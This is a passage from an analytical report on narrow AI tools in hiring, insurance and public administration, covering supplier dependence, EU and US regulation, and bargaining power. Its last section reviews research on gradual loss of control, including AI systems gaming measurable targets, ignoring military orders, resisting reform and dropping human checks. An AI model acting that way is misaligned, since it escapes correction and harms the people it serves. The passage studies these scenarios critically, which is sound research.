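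OpenAI said in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms of service. It accused Twitter of breaking a contract after Elon Musk bought it, and said Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it a limited period to cancel after a change of ownership, a clause that Cursor's programmers had done nothing to trigger.

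Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. He said OpenAI accounted for about 5% of Cursor's user traffic and that the two companies were talking. Users would still be able to connect their own OpenAI accounts or reach the models through Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud. Anthropic said it would provide more computing power for its Claude models in Cursor, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*. It is unclear whether OpenAI cut off access on the proposed date.

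Cursor was well placed to cope with losing a supplier because it had several other models, a very rich owner and 76 days' notice. A small vendor whose hiring tool runs entirely on one model would have to find a replacement, rewrite its instructions, check that scores still mean the same thing and repeat its bias tests. If it could not finish in 76 days, its clients might have to choose between a poorly tested tool and no tool.

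The power to withdraw access can also protect people. If a developer discovers that a vendor is using its model to screen out disabled applicants, it can cut off the vendor much faster than a court could act. But the same contract terms let a developer cut off a customer because of who owns the customer's business, and the people who depend on the product have no say in either case.

### Is control concentrating?

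The case that control is concentrating is strongest for cloud computing. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority finished an investigation of that market in July 2025. It estimated that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30% to 40% of British customers' spending on cloud infrastructure, while Google, the next largest, received 5% to 10%. Fewer than 1% of customers switched provider in a year.

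A common measure of concentration, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, is the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. Amazon and Microsoft alone contribute at least 30² + 30² = 1,800, and Google and the smaller providers push the total higher. US merger guidelines describe a market as highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800.

Cloud providers also have close ties to model developers. In January 2025, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They warned that such deals could make it harder for model developers to switch cloud providers and could give the cloud companies sensitive information about their partners. Vendors that buy from several model developers may therefore still depend on the same two or three cloud companies.

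Market shares for AI models are harder to interpret. Revenue figures miss models that companies run on their own computers, and user counts do not show which products depend on which model. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) observes that researchers have done relatively little to document the relationships between organisations in AI supply chains. A regulator would need records of these relationships to know how many hiring tools would fail if one developer withdrew its model.

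Open-weight models are one reason control may spread out. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers the model learned in training, so that others can run it on their own or rented computers. A vendor with a copy can keep using it unchanged even if the developer stops distributing it. The supermarket's threshold of 70 would then mean the same next year as it does now, and an auditor could rerun old applications to see how they scored. But the vendor would have to fix faults itself, and the developer might not be able to stop misuse.

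AI systems controlled by many companies can still make the same mistakes. If 50 vendors each download the same open-weight model, no company can cut all of them off, but all 50 could have the same blind spot. A rule that encouraged vendors to use open-weight models could make them less dependent on large developers without reducing algorithmic monoculture, the reliance of many systems on the same model.

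Many narrow tools do not need a general-purpose model. A bank can train a small fraud model on its own records, and a software team can write simple claims rules by hand. An organisation that builds its own tool can choose the tool's objective, when to update it and what it logs, provided it has staff who understand these choices. Building in-house does not give the people affected any more say over the tool. The Australian government wrote its own rules for Robodebt, an automated welfare debt scheme, and recipients could not take their claims to another department.

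A client's remaining check on a vendor is to switch to another, which works only if switching is cheap enough. Suppose a rival offers a hiring tool for £50,000 a year, but moving records, testing the new tool and retraining staff would cost £35,000, or about £11,700 a year over a three-year contract. The existing vendor can then charge up to about £61,700 a year before the client saves money by leaving. It could also refuse a request for better logs if the client values them at less than the cost of moving. Shared data formats and a contractual right to export records would reduce this advantage.

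Both sides of this argument have good evidence, but about different parts of the supply chain. A few companies provide most cloud computing, while a vendor with a narrow task can often choose among several models or do without a large one. Neither fact determines who controls the scores. Even a vendor with 2% of the market has a great deal of control over the scores of everyone who applies to its clients, and this control can't be measured by cloud spending.

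### How people can contest or bargain

Applicants have the least bargaining power in the chain. They do not buy the tool, and an employer with 600 applications loses little if one person objects to being scored. Experts quoted in Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent* suggest that few lawsuits challenge hiring software partly because many applicants do not know employers use it.

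A notice on the application form would help, but it would not give applicants much to bargain with. An applicant would benefit more from a record of whether a tool scored her, what the score was and whether anyone opened her application. Many of the people in the Workday case are arguing about these facts years after they applied, and an employer that kept such records could settle them in minutes.

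People who already have a job can bargain together. In Germany, employees can elect a works council, and an employer needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff. The council must also approve any guidelines for selecting people to hire or dismiss, and since 2021 the law has stated that this includes guidelines drawn up with the help of AI. A works council could therefore insist that recruiters read a sample of low-ranked applications, or that nobody change the scoring without telling the council first. Councils need to understand the software to make such demands, so German law also makes it easier for them to bring in an outside expert on AI.

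Workers without a works council can sometimes get information through privacy law. In April 2023, in cases supported by a drivers' union, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola to tell drivers more about automated decisions that affected their work, including decisions to remove some of them from Uber's app. The companies had cited trade secrets, but the court ruled that this did not justify withholding all the information. Drivers get such information only after the decision, and some may have been without income for months by then. The information is more useful when a union collects it from many drivers, because their combined records can show patterns that one driver's records cannot.

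Citizens dealing with a government usually cannot go elsewhere. They can appeal, complain to an ombudsman, vote or join a group action. Individual appeals did not stop Robodebt, and people won large-scale compensation only through a group action.

Large buyers could do some of this bargaining before anyone is harmed. A health service or a national retailer can make a contract conditional on advance notice of updates, the right to keep the old version during testing, access to logs, and permission for independent tests whose results the vendor cannot keep confidential. A small firm lacks this leverage and will probably accept the vendor's standard terms. Small firms could buy through a trade association, or a public body could publish the terms it obtained so that others can ask for them. But a buyer's interests can differ from those of the people being scored. An employer that wants to fill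 vacancies cheaply may be satisfied with a tool that wrongly rejects good applicants, as long as enough good ones remain.

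## Which laws reach narrow systems?

An employer that can fill its vacancies has little reason to bargain on behalf of the applicants its software wrongly rejects. The law can protect those applicants, but only if it covers the software.

AI laws set their coverage in two main ways. Use-based rules cover systems that do certain kinds of work, such as hiring or credit scoring, while capability-based rules cover models that have certain abilities or took a great deal of computing to train. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) contains both, regulating AI systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2025). The use-based part matters most for narrow systems.

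### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a system "high-risk" in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the list is exhaustive, so a system in one of these areas is high-risk only if its particular use is listed.

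The high-risk list includes filtering job applications, scoring people's credit, deciding who qualifies for essential public benefits, and pricing life and health insurance. It does not include setting rents, so software that recommends a tenant's rent would not be high-risk, although a credit score that helps a landlord choose the tenant would be.

High-risk status brings duties on risk management, data quality, transparency, human oversight and registration. Vendors, which the Act calls providers, carry most of them. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell workers before using the system on them. They must also tell people when the system helps make a decision about them, so an applicant could learn that a tool had scored her without suing.

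A vendor cannot keep a system out of the AI Act's high-risk category just by requiring a person, such as a recruiter, to approve each result, because the category depends on the system's intended purpose. Whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies, by contrast, depends partly on how heavily a decision-maker relies on a score.

The vendor's own documents, including its instructions, advertising and technical files, establish a product's intended purpose. If a vendor presents a product as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat those uses as intended. If the advertising shows the product ranking job applicants, a line in the terms of service excluding that use would not help the vendor. A customer can also take on the vendor's duties by changing a product's purpose, for example by using a general writing assistant to score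 CVs.

Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, criticise the Act for relying on a fixed purpose. They argue that nobody can foresee all the steps an AI agent will take, and that the division between vendor and deployer breaks down when a customer connects an open-weight model to tools and a live database. The objection is weaker for a CV ranker, whose purpose fits in one sentence. The rule on changing a product's purpose also answers part of the objection, but it does not settle who is to blame when the model and the customer's additions jointly cause a fault.

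The definition of AI leaves a more serious gap for narrow systems. The Act covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and the Commission accepts that some automated decision-making falls outside the Act. Robodebt followed fixed rules that officials had written, so the Act would probably not have covered it, even though Annex III includes AI systems that reclaim benefits.

### When a listed use is exempt

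Article 6(3) of the Act exempts a system with a listed use if it meets any one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting files, finding duplicates or sorting documents into fixed categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, such as by tidying the language of a finished promotion report without changing the rating.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed assessment without proper human review. An example is a tool that finds inconsistencies in a teacher's grading.
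- It performs a preparatory task, such as finding the legal provisions an official will need.

"Narrow" has a more restricted meaning in "narrow procedural task" than in "narrow AI". A CV ranker does only one task, but the European Commission does not consider ranking a narrow procedural task, because it involves judging which applications are better. A tool that checks applicants' professional licences against an official register does qualify. It reports only whether a licence is confirmed, and staff follow up any problem.

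Small differences in design can change whether a tool is exempt or high-risk. An AI tool that turns a recruiter's list of tasks and qualifications into a job advert is exempt. If the tool decides which qualifications the job requires, it is high-risk, because it influences who can get the job.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, but using those facts to predict who will resign would be. The rule protects staff as well as applicants. In one of the Commission's examples, a tool that checks past hiring decisions for inconsistencies loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

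Vendors decide for themselves whether their systems qualify for the exemption. They have to document their reasoning and register each system in an EU database, where outsiders can see which systems vendors claim are exempt. Authorities can reclassify a system and fine a vendor that misclassified it to avoid the rules. But vendors have a financial interest in claiming the exemption, and authorities may not have the staff to check many of the entries.

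The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act, but Jones Day expects authorities to use them as a benchmark (*Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk Under the AI Act*, 2026). The Commission published the draft in May 2026, and some of its examples could change in the final version.

### The delay and the systems it leaves out

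The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. Before then, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which is separate from the proposed changes to the GDPR. The omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
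| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Technical standards and some of the national authorities that will enforce the Act were not ready on time. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the new dates do not depend on when the standards are ready, and advises companies not to count on another extension.

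The transitional rule may matter more than the delay. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to meet them only if its design later changes significantly. A vendor could launch a CV ranker in November 2027 and sell it to private employers for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. The rule also gives the vendor a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would make the tool fairer. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not they change.

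Parts of the Act already apply to narrow tools. Since February 2025 it has banned practices such as social scoring and, with exceptions for medical and safety uses, recognising emotions at work. An employer that scores its staff's moods from their faces risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What capability-based laws leave out

Many capability-based laws use training compute, the number of calculations needed to train a model, as a rough measure of its abilities. For most language models, a good approximation is:

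training compute ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

*N* is the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training), and *D* is the number of tokens (small pieces of text) in its training data. Training a CV-ranking model with 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens would take about 6 × 10^18 calculations.

In July 2025 the Commission issued guidelines on which models count as general-purpose under the AI Act. As a first test, a model counts if its training took more than 10^23 calculations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training the CV-ranking model took about 1/17,000 of that many calculations, so it does not meet the test.

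A model trained with more computation than the threshold is still not general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks competently. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained only to transcribe speech. It generates text, and its training took 10^24 calculations, ten times the threshold.

Most vendors that adapt someone else's general-purpose model also avoid the developer's duties. The guidelines suggest that a company becomes the provider of a modified model if the extra training uses more than a third of the original compute. Suppose a model has 10 billion parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, which took about 1.2 × 10^23 calculations. A vendor would need more than 4 × 10^22 calculations to cross that threshold. Training the model on 100 million tokens of CVs would take only about 6 × 10^18.

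US frontier laws set a much higher threshold. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of general models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar, and Illinois SB 315 also targets frontier developers. A software company with billions in revenue is outside SB 53 if it has not trained a frontier model.

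These laws address different dangers from those that narrow systems pose. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving a frontier model. Robodebt raised unlawful debts of roughly that value, but it did so through many separate letters and without any model.

Training compute is also a poor guide to what a product can do once someone connects it to other systems. Osmond and Jego contrast two models: a very large one that only writes text, and a smaller, older one that runs in a continuous loop and can change a database. The smaller model can do more without a person's approval, although a compute threshold might exclude it.

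### State and city laws in the United States

California has several rules that apply based on how a system is used. Regulations in force since October 2025 confirm that the state's employment discrimination law applies to automated tools and require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. From January 2027, separate privacy rules will apply to automated decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Businesses will have to notify people beforehand, explain decisions on request and, with exceptions, let them opt out.

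The privacy rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A person counts as involved in a decision only if they know how to interpret the technology's output, consider other relevant information and have the authority to change the decision. Doctors who signed denials in batches without opening the files, as Cigna's reportedly did, would not meet that standard.

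In 2026 California also passed a law on firing decisions made by AI alone. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed an earlier bill on the subject, SB 7, in October 2025. How well such a law protects workers depends on how much human involvement it requires. If a manager's quick approval were enough, employers could comply without giving workers a real review.

Colorado passed a broader law in 2024 that would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions about work, housing, insurance and other important matters. Legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a lighter law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law relies mainly on notices, explanations of adverse decisions and a chance to have a person review those decisions.

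New York City has the most experience enforcing a hiring-software law. Since July 2023, employers there have needed an independent bias audit before using certain automated hiring tools. They must repeat the audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates in advance.

Few employers appear to have published audit reports or notices. For *Null Compliance* (2024), by Lucas Wright and colleagues, student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law, because some may not have used such tools. The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor or overrides a human conclusion. An employer can therefore decide that its tool isn't covered because its recruiters give other factors equal weight, and outsiders can't easily check.

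Enforcement has been weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. The city had received only two complaints in two years, which is unsurprising because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them.

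The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws. Congress considered a moratorium on them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop it in July 2025. In an executive order that December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states that had them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress had not passed a general pre-emption statute by October 2026. Employers therefore still have to follow the state and city rules, although a court could strike some of them down.

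### Rules for platform workers

The EU's Platform Work Directive covers people who find work through an app or website, such as couriers, drivers and online tutors. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law, a year before the AI Act's duties on hiring and management software begin.

Platforms will have to tell workers about the automated systems that monitor them or affect their pay, tasks and accounts. They will also have to evaluate these systems at least every two years, explain important decisions and review them on request. Only a person may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. The directive also bans some uses of data, including processing workers' private conversations or emotional state.

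The European Commission's examples of high-risk systems include a tutoring platform that scores tutors on ratings, completed lessons and punctuality. If a tutor's score stays below four out of five for three weeks, the platform automatically suspends their account for a month. Once the directive is part of national law, a person would have to make that decision.

The directive covers systems that support decisions as well as those that make them, whether or not they use AI, so a platform could not avoid it by replacing a trained model with a simple formula. This makes it a better template than the AI Act for preventing harms like Robodebt's, but it applies only to platform work.

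### Four tools in one firm

Suppose a private health insurer has customers and staff in Dublin, Los Angeles and New York City. It uses one tool to file incoming CVs and claims letters, another to rank job applicants, a third to schedule call-centre shifts and a fourth to triage claims.

| Tool | EU AI Act, under the draft guidelines | Main US rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Document sorter** | Exempt for CVs if it only organises them, but the vendor has to register it. Filing claims letters is not a listed use. | Little that is specific to AI |
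| **CV ranker** | High-risk from 2 December 2027, unless it was already on the market and has not changed significantly | New York City's audit law since July 2023, California's discrimination rules since October 2025 and its privacy rules from January 2027 |
| **Shift scheduler** | Not high-risk if it uses only availability. High-risk from 2 December 2027 if it uses punctuality or ratings, with the same exception for older systems. | California's discrimination rules now, and possibly its privacy rules from January 2027 |
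| **Claims triage tool** | Not high-risk if it only checks whether claims are valid or how much to pay | California's law on medical reviews since January 2025 |

Whether the shift scheduler is high-risk depends on the data it uses. A version that only matches free workers to empty shifts is not high-risk. It becomes high-risk if the insurer switches on a feature that gives the best shifts to people who rarely refuse one, because the tool is then evaluating behaviour. The Platform Work Directive would not apply, since the call-centre staff are ordinary employees.

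The claims tool could be subject to fewer duties than a tool that allocates shifts, even though it might reject a claim for cancer treatment. Annex III covers assessing people's risk and setting their premiums for health insurance, but the Commission regards checking a claim as a separate activity, while accepting that the outcome may affect how people benefit from their insurance. European data protection law would still apply, including Article 22 of the GDPR if the tool rejects claims by itself.

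California's medical review law partly fills this gap. Only a doctor or other qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, and an insurer's AI has to take the patient's own circumstances into account. Like Annex III, the law regulates AI by how it is used, but legislators wrote it specifically for decisions about medical necessity.

Connecting the tools can also change whether one is exempt. If the sorter extracts each applicant's years of experience and passes them to the ranker, the European Commission would assess the two as one system, and the sorter would lose its exemption. If the sorter only stores the CVs in a database that recruiters can search, it would probably stay exempt.

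### Should the law treat the tools as a set?

Zysman and Nitzberg (2020) argued against assessing tools one at a time. In *Governing AI*, published by the Wilson Center, a US research institute, they wrote that AI applications belong to a suite of digital tools that "must ultimately be regulated as a set". The set includes AI, digital platforms, large collections of data and computing power. Platforms gather the data that AI needs, and AI makes the platforms more powerful. Regulating AI alone, they argued, would be like making rules for steam engines and ignoring the factories that used them.

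Their paper was meant to raise questions and did not test this claim. It also covered technologies that depend on one another, so it does not directly support assessing a sorter, a ranker and a scheduler together. But a similar argument applies when several tools affect the same person.

Suppose an employer screens applicants in four stages, with a different tool at each. Every stage advances 50% of white applicants and 45% of Black applicants. The Black applicants' rate is 90% of the white applicants' rate, above the regulators' 80% warning level, so each tool passes when an auditor checks it separately. But out of 1,000 applicants from each group, about 63 white applicants and 41 Black applicants get through all four stages. The overall ratio is 0.9^4, or about 66%, which is below the warning level.

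New York City's law requires an audit of each tool, so it could miss this. US federal guidelines on employment discrimination, adopted in 1978, told employers to look first at the results of the whole selection process, and to examine the separate stages if those results were unequal. The Commission's rule on connected systems could help in Europe too, but it mainly determines whether a system is high-risk and does not give any one vendor the results from all four stages.

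The insurer's tools should also be looked at together because they may share a supplier. All four could be fair and accurate, and still stop working at the same time because they run on the same cloud service. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and to consider whether they depend too heavily on one of them. The Act does not cover a hospital or supermarket with the same tools.

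Regulating every combination would be impractical. A firm with 300 tools has 44,850 possible pairs, and in most pairs the tools are unrelated. Zysman and Nitzberg's claim is therefore too broad if it means that every tool needs a joint assessment, but it is persuasive for tools that contribute to the same decision or depend on the same supplier. Usually only the deployer knows which tools these are, so a duty to assess them together would have to fall mainly on the deployer.

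### Whether older laws are enough

Most of the legal remedies for the harms described so far came from laws that were not written for AI. Robodebt was unlawful under ordinary social security law, and tenants' complaints about rent-setting software relied on competition law. The lawsuit against Workday uses decades-old discrimination statutes. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission used its general consumer protection powers to ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid for five years from using facial recognition for security, after the chain's system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters.

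These laws have three advantages. They do not depend on a definition of AI, so a company cannot escape them by using a spreadsheet. They have no exemption for systems that were on the market before a certain date. They also leave ordinary tools alone until someone complains, which spares small vendors a lot of paperwork.

Regulators can also adapt these laws. Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abusive Exclusionary Conduct* reports the Commission's view that the growing use of algorithms may lead to more findings of collective dominance, in which several firms together hold a dominant position without any agreement. This could help with pricing software that never passes messages between competitors. But it would not necessarily help the tenants, because the guidelines deal with conduct that shuts out rivals, and the tenants complain that rents are too high.

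The main weakness of relying on older laws is that people have to discover a harm and prove it. Robodebt began in 2015, and a court approved the latest settlement in 2026. Applicants who suspect discrimination usually lack the data to show it. Political priorities also affect enforcement. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to disparate impact cases, which are often the most practical way to challenge a biased algorithm. Individuals can still sue, but they have far fewer resources than federal agencies.

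New York City's experience suggests that a dedicated AI law may not do better than older laws. The city's law added audits and notices, but employers could decide that they were not covered, and officials rarely found violations. The most useful new rules are probably those that make older laws easier to enforce, such as requirements to keep records, tell people about a tool and explain its part in a decision. The AI Act will require these for the insurer's CV ranker but not for the claims tool, if the draft guidelines stand. A customer in Dublin whose claim the tool rejects would then have to rely on data protection law and the terms of her policy.

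## Can a society lose control of its institutions without AGI?

Robodebt ended because other institutions still worked. Lawyers brought test cases, the Solicitor-General gave the government unwelcome advice, and a public inquiry later questioned the officials responsible. Several researchers argue that AI could gradually weaken institutions like these, until elections, courts and markets still exist but people can no longer control them. Most of these researchers had in mind AI far more capable than a claims triage tool, but some steps in their arguments require only narrow systems.

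### Sudden and gradual catastrophes

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of some other permanent loss of humanity's potential. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause such a catastrophe. On the "decisive" view, the cause is a single overwhelming event brought about by an AI much more capable than people. On the "accumulative" view, smaller harms build up until they pass a critical threshold. People usually discuss these smaller harms as ethical or social problems rather than as threats to humanity's survival.

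*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises the scenario Kasirzadeh uses to illustrate the accumulative view. In this scenario, manipulation, security threats, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights slowly weaken society, and a chain of events then leads to an irreversible collapse.

Narrow systems can already cause several of these harms, so the accumulative view seems to fit them better. However, that view describes how harm builds up without specifying the kind of AI involved. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) allows for AI of varying competence in its account of gradual loss of control. But in its flowchart, AI pushes people out of economically viable jobs until they cannot afford to live, which would be hard to do with narrow systems.

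### Institutions that pursue what they can measure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, describes a catastrophe that begins with ordinary performance targets. The first part of the essay can be set out in five steps:

1. Some goals are much easier to measure than others. A police force can count reported crimes more easily than the crimes it prevents. (This needs no AI.)
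2. Machine learning makes organisations much better at reaching measurable goals, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that raise the score. (Narrow systems are enough.)
3. The scores keep improving after they have stopped reflecting what people wanted. (Narrow systems are enough.)
4. People respond with better measures and new restrictions. Eventually the whole arrangement becomes too complex for them to understand, and they have to automate the repairs too. (This needs general AI, unless people simply give up trying to understand it.)
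5. The automated systems collectively work against any large attempt at reform. (This needs AI that is general and probably autonomous.)

Suppose a police force uses a narrow system to adjust its online crime report form, with the target of reducing the number of reports. The system might make the form longer so that more victims give up. A commenter on Christiano's essay suggested a similar example and expected people to notice quickly what the system was doing.

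Christiano expects law enforcement to eventually go much further by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. To hide a rise in burglaries for several years, a system would have to deal with victim surveys, insurance claims and journalists. A program that only adjusts forms cannot do this. A police chief could try with the help of narrow tools, but voters and courts have dealt with dishonest police chiefs before.

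Christiano didn't mean the argument to apply specifically to narrow systems. In the discussion below the essay, he wrote that he expected potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before a period of extremely rapid technological change, so the stage he described might be brief. Carl Shulman, another researcher, thought that stage would be unstable, because people would either use fairly well-behaved AI to build better AI and undo most of the damage, or become unable to undo it and soon lose control almost completely. Christiano thought it more likely than not that people would avoid a catastrophe.

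The second part of his essay concerns systems that understand the world well and seek influence for themselves. In one version, military leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored. This scenario requires autonomy, because a narrow system has no aims that would lead it to refuse an order, though it can fail to carry one out because of a fault.

### Companies that serve each other

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (Critch, 2021) tells a story in which developers create software that analyses a company's cash flow and communications and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers let it direct their staff, and companies that don't use it fall behind. Highly automated companies in construction, materials and utilities begin to trade mainly with one another, using robots to make almost anything they need.

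Regulators lose track of what these companies are doing. The companies are also hard to take to court, because they sell people plenty of cheap goods. By the time people realise that this "production web" no longer serves them, they depend on it too heavily to shut it down. It eventually uses up resources that people need to survive.

Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers do, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. Each version ends the same way because competition drives the process, no matter who takes each step. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where if one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person rejoins them. Correcting a single company or AI system might therefore achieve very little.

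Narrow systems are enough for the competitive part of the scenario. For example, an insurer whose doctors read every file has a cost that a rival can avoid by having its own doctors sign denials in batches, as Cigna's reportedly did. The rest requires much more, because software that manages staff, negotiates deals and upgrades itself is both general and autonomous, and software restricted to digital work cannot mine ore or pour concrete.

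Critics asked why a company that works for its shareholders would stop benefiting them. Critch answered that boards would tell their software to stop checking decisions with them, because the checks slowed the company down. Every board would prefer that all companies kept the checks, but the only company to keep them would fall behind its competitors. A claims manager can face the same pressure to drop a manual review. With narrow tools, though, the manager still understands the business well enough to bring the review back.

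### When institutions need people less

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) suggests that institutions serve people partly because of voting and consumer choice, but that their need for people may matter more, though it is less visible. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need workers and customers, so both have an incentive to keep people educated and reasonably content. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens.

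Their argument makes six claims:

| Claim | Kind of AI it needs |
|---|---|
| Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically | None |
| People keep them that way by making deliberate choices, and by supplying labour and thought that institutions need | None |
| If institutions need people less, people lose influence over them | Narrow systems for a partial loss, general AI for a nearly complete one |
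| Where institutions already profit from harming people, AI helps them do it more effectively | Narrow systems |
| Problems in one area spread to others, as when companies use their profits to influence laws | None, though AI could speed this up |
| People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes | General AI, and robots for physical work |

People as a whole could lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its deployer asked, so the argument is relevant to systems without autonomy.

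Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have less and less say in economic and political decisions. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Narrow systems could contribute to relative disempowerment, but it is much harder to see how they could cause the absolute kind while most people still have jobs that machines cannot do.

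### A state automated piece by piece

Suppose 40,000 of a country's 10 million workers are officials who handle taxes, benefits and payments. The government automates their digital work one task at a time, using a separate narrow system for each.

| Task automated | What officials stop knowing | What a strike or refusal no longer stops | What going back requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sorting letters** | What people write when their problem fits no category | New cases entering the system | Staff to read the post |
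| **Deciding benefit claims** | How the rules affect particular families | Decisions under a rule that caseworkers believe is unlawful | Trained caseworkers |
| **Assessing tax** | Why firms and households fall behind | Tax demands | Experienced inspectors |
| **Releasing payments** | Whom the state is paying, and whom it has cut off | A freeze on the pensions of a minister's opponents | Officials who must approve unusual payments |
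| **Sorting complaints** | Which of the other systems is going wrong | The dismissal of valid complaints | Staff to read a sample |

A caseworker who decides 30 claims a week may notice that a new rule is hurting seasonal workers, but a manager who sees only the average processing time will not. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano describes a world in which very few people understand the most important domains. He is talking about much more capable AI, but a ministry could create the same problem on a small scale by letting its caseworkers retire without hiring replacements.

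Officials' knowledge does not always prevent abuse, since Robodebt ran for years despite early legal warnings. But the court cases and the public inquiry would have been much harder if nobody had understood its method.

A strike by the 40,000 officials would once have stopped pensions within weeks. After automation, the state may need only 400 engineers and contract managers to keep payments running. Those 400 could still stop payments, as could a vendor or a cloud provider. Automation has moved the power to stop payments from a large workforce to a small one, which a government can more easily win over with high pay or replace with loyal staff.

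But the state still depends on its citizens for money. The 40,000 officials are only 0.4% of the workforce, so automating all their work hardly changes who pays tax. For the state to stop depending on workers, wages across the economy would have to shrink. The table assumes that the state taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, and national income stays at 100.

| Wages as a share of national income | Tax from wages | Tax from profits | Share of tax that comes from wages |
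|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 50% | 15 | 10 | 60% |
| 30% | 9 | 14 | 39% |
| 10% | 3 | 18 | 14% |

At these rates, wages would have to fall below 40% of national income before profits brought in more than half the tax. Kulveit and colleagues report that labour's share of US national output has stayed at around 60% for over a century. Narrow systems could reduce it, but a fall of 20 percentage points would be far larger than any change in that period.

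The state can reverse most of these steps if it keeps people who know how to do the work. Suppose it had 2,000 caseworkers and keeps 100 of them to decide a random 5% of claims by hand. If the software turns out to be unlawful, and each of the 100 can train five newcomers a year, the state can rebuild the workforce in about four years. If it keeps no caseworkers, it first has to find someone who can teach the job.

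Waiting makes this harder. Kulveit and colleagues point out that people and firms stop investing in skills they expect machines to replace, so students may avoid casework even before the government has automated it. Dismissing the last experienced staff is therefore probably the most dangerous step, although it may look like a minor budget saving.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment: people have lost meaningful influence, and they will never again have a realistic way to restore it. The automated state could partly meet the first condition, but it does not meet the second while people can still retrain staff, replace ministers and cancel contracts.

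In a 2021 interview on the AXRP podcast, Christiano said change could become irreversible because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including AI systems, would eventually oppose reversing it. Narrow systems cannot object. Vendors could lobby against a reversal, and citizens who like receiving payments quickly might vote against one, but those are familiar political obstacles.

### Power without many helpers

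A ruler who wants to cancel an election usually needs help from thousands of people. Police officers have to make arrests, clerks have to alter records, and soldiers have to follow orders. Any of them might refuse, work slowly or warn the public. If software does their work, a small group could seize or keep power with far fewer helpers.

If *n* people have to cooperate and each independently has a chance *r* of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses is:

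(1 − *r*)^*n*

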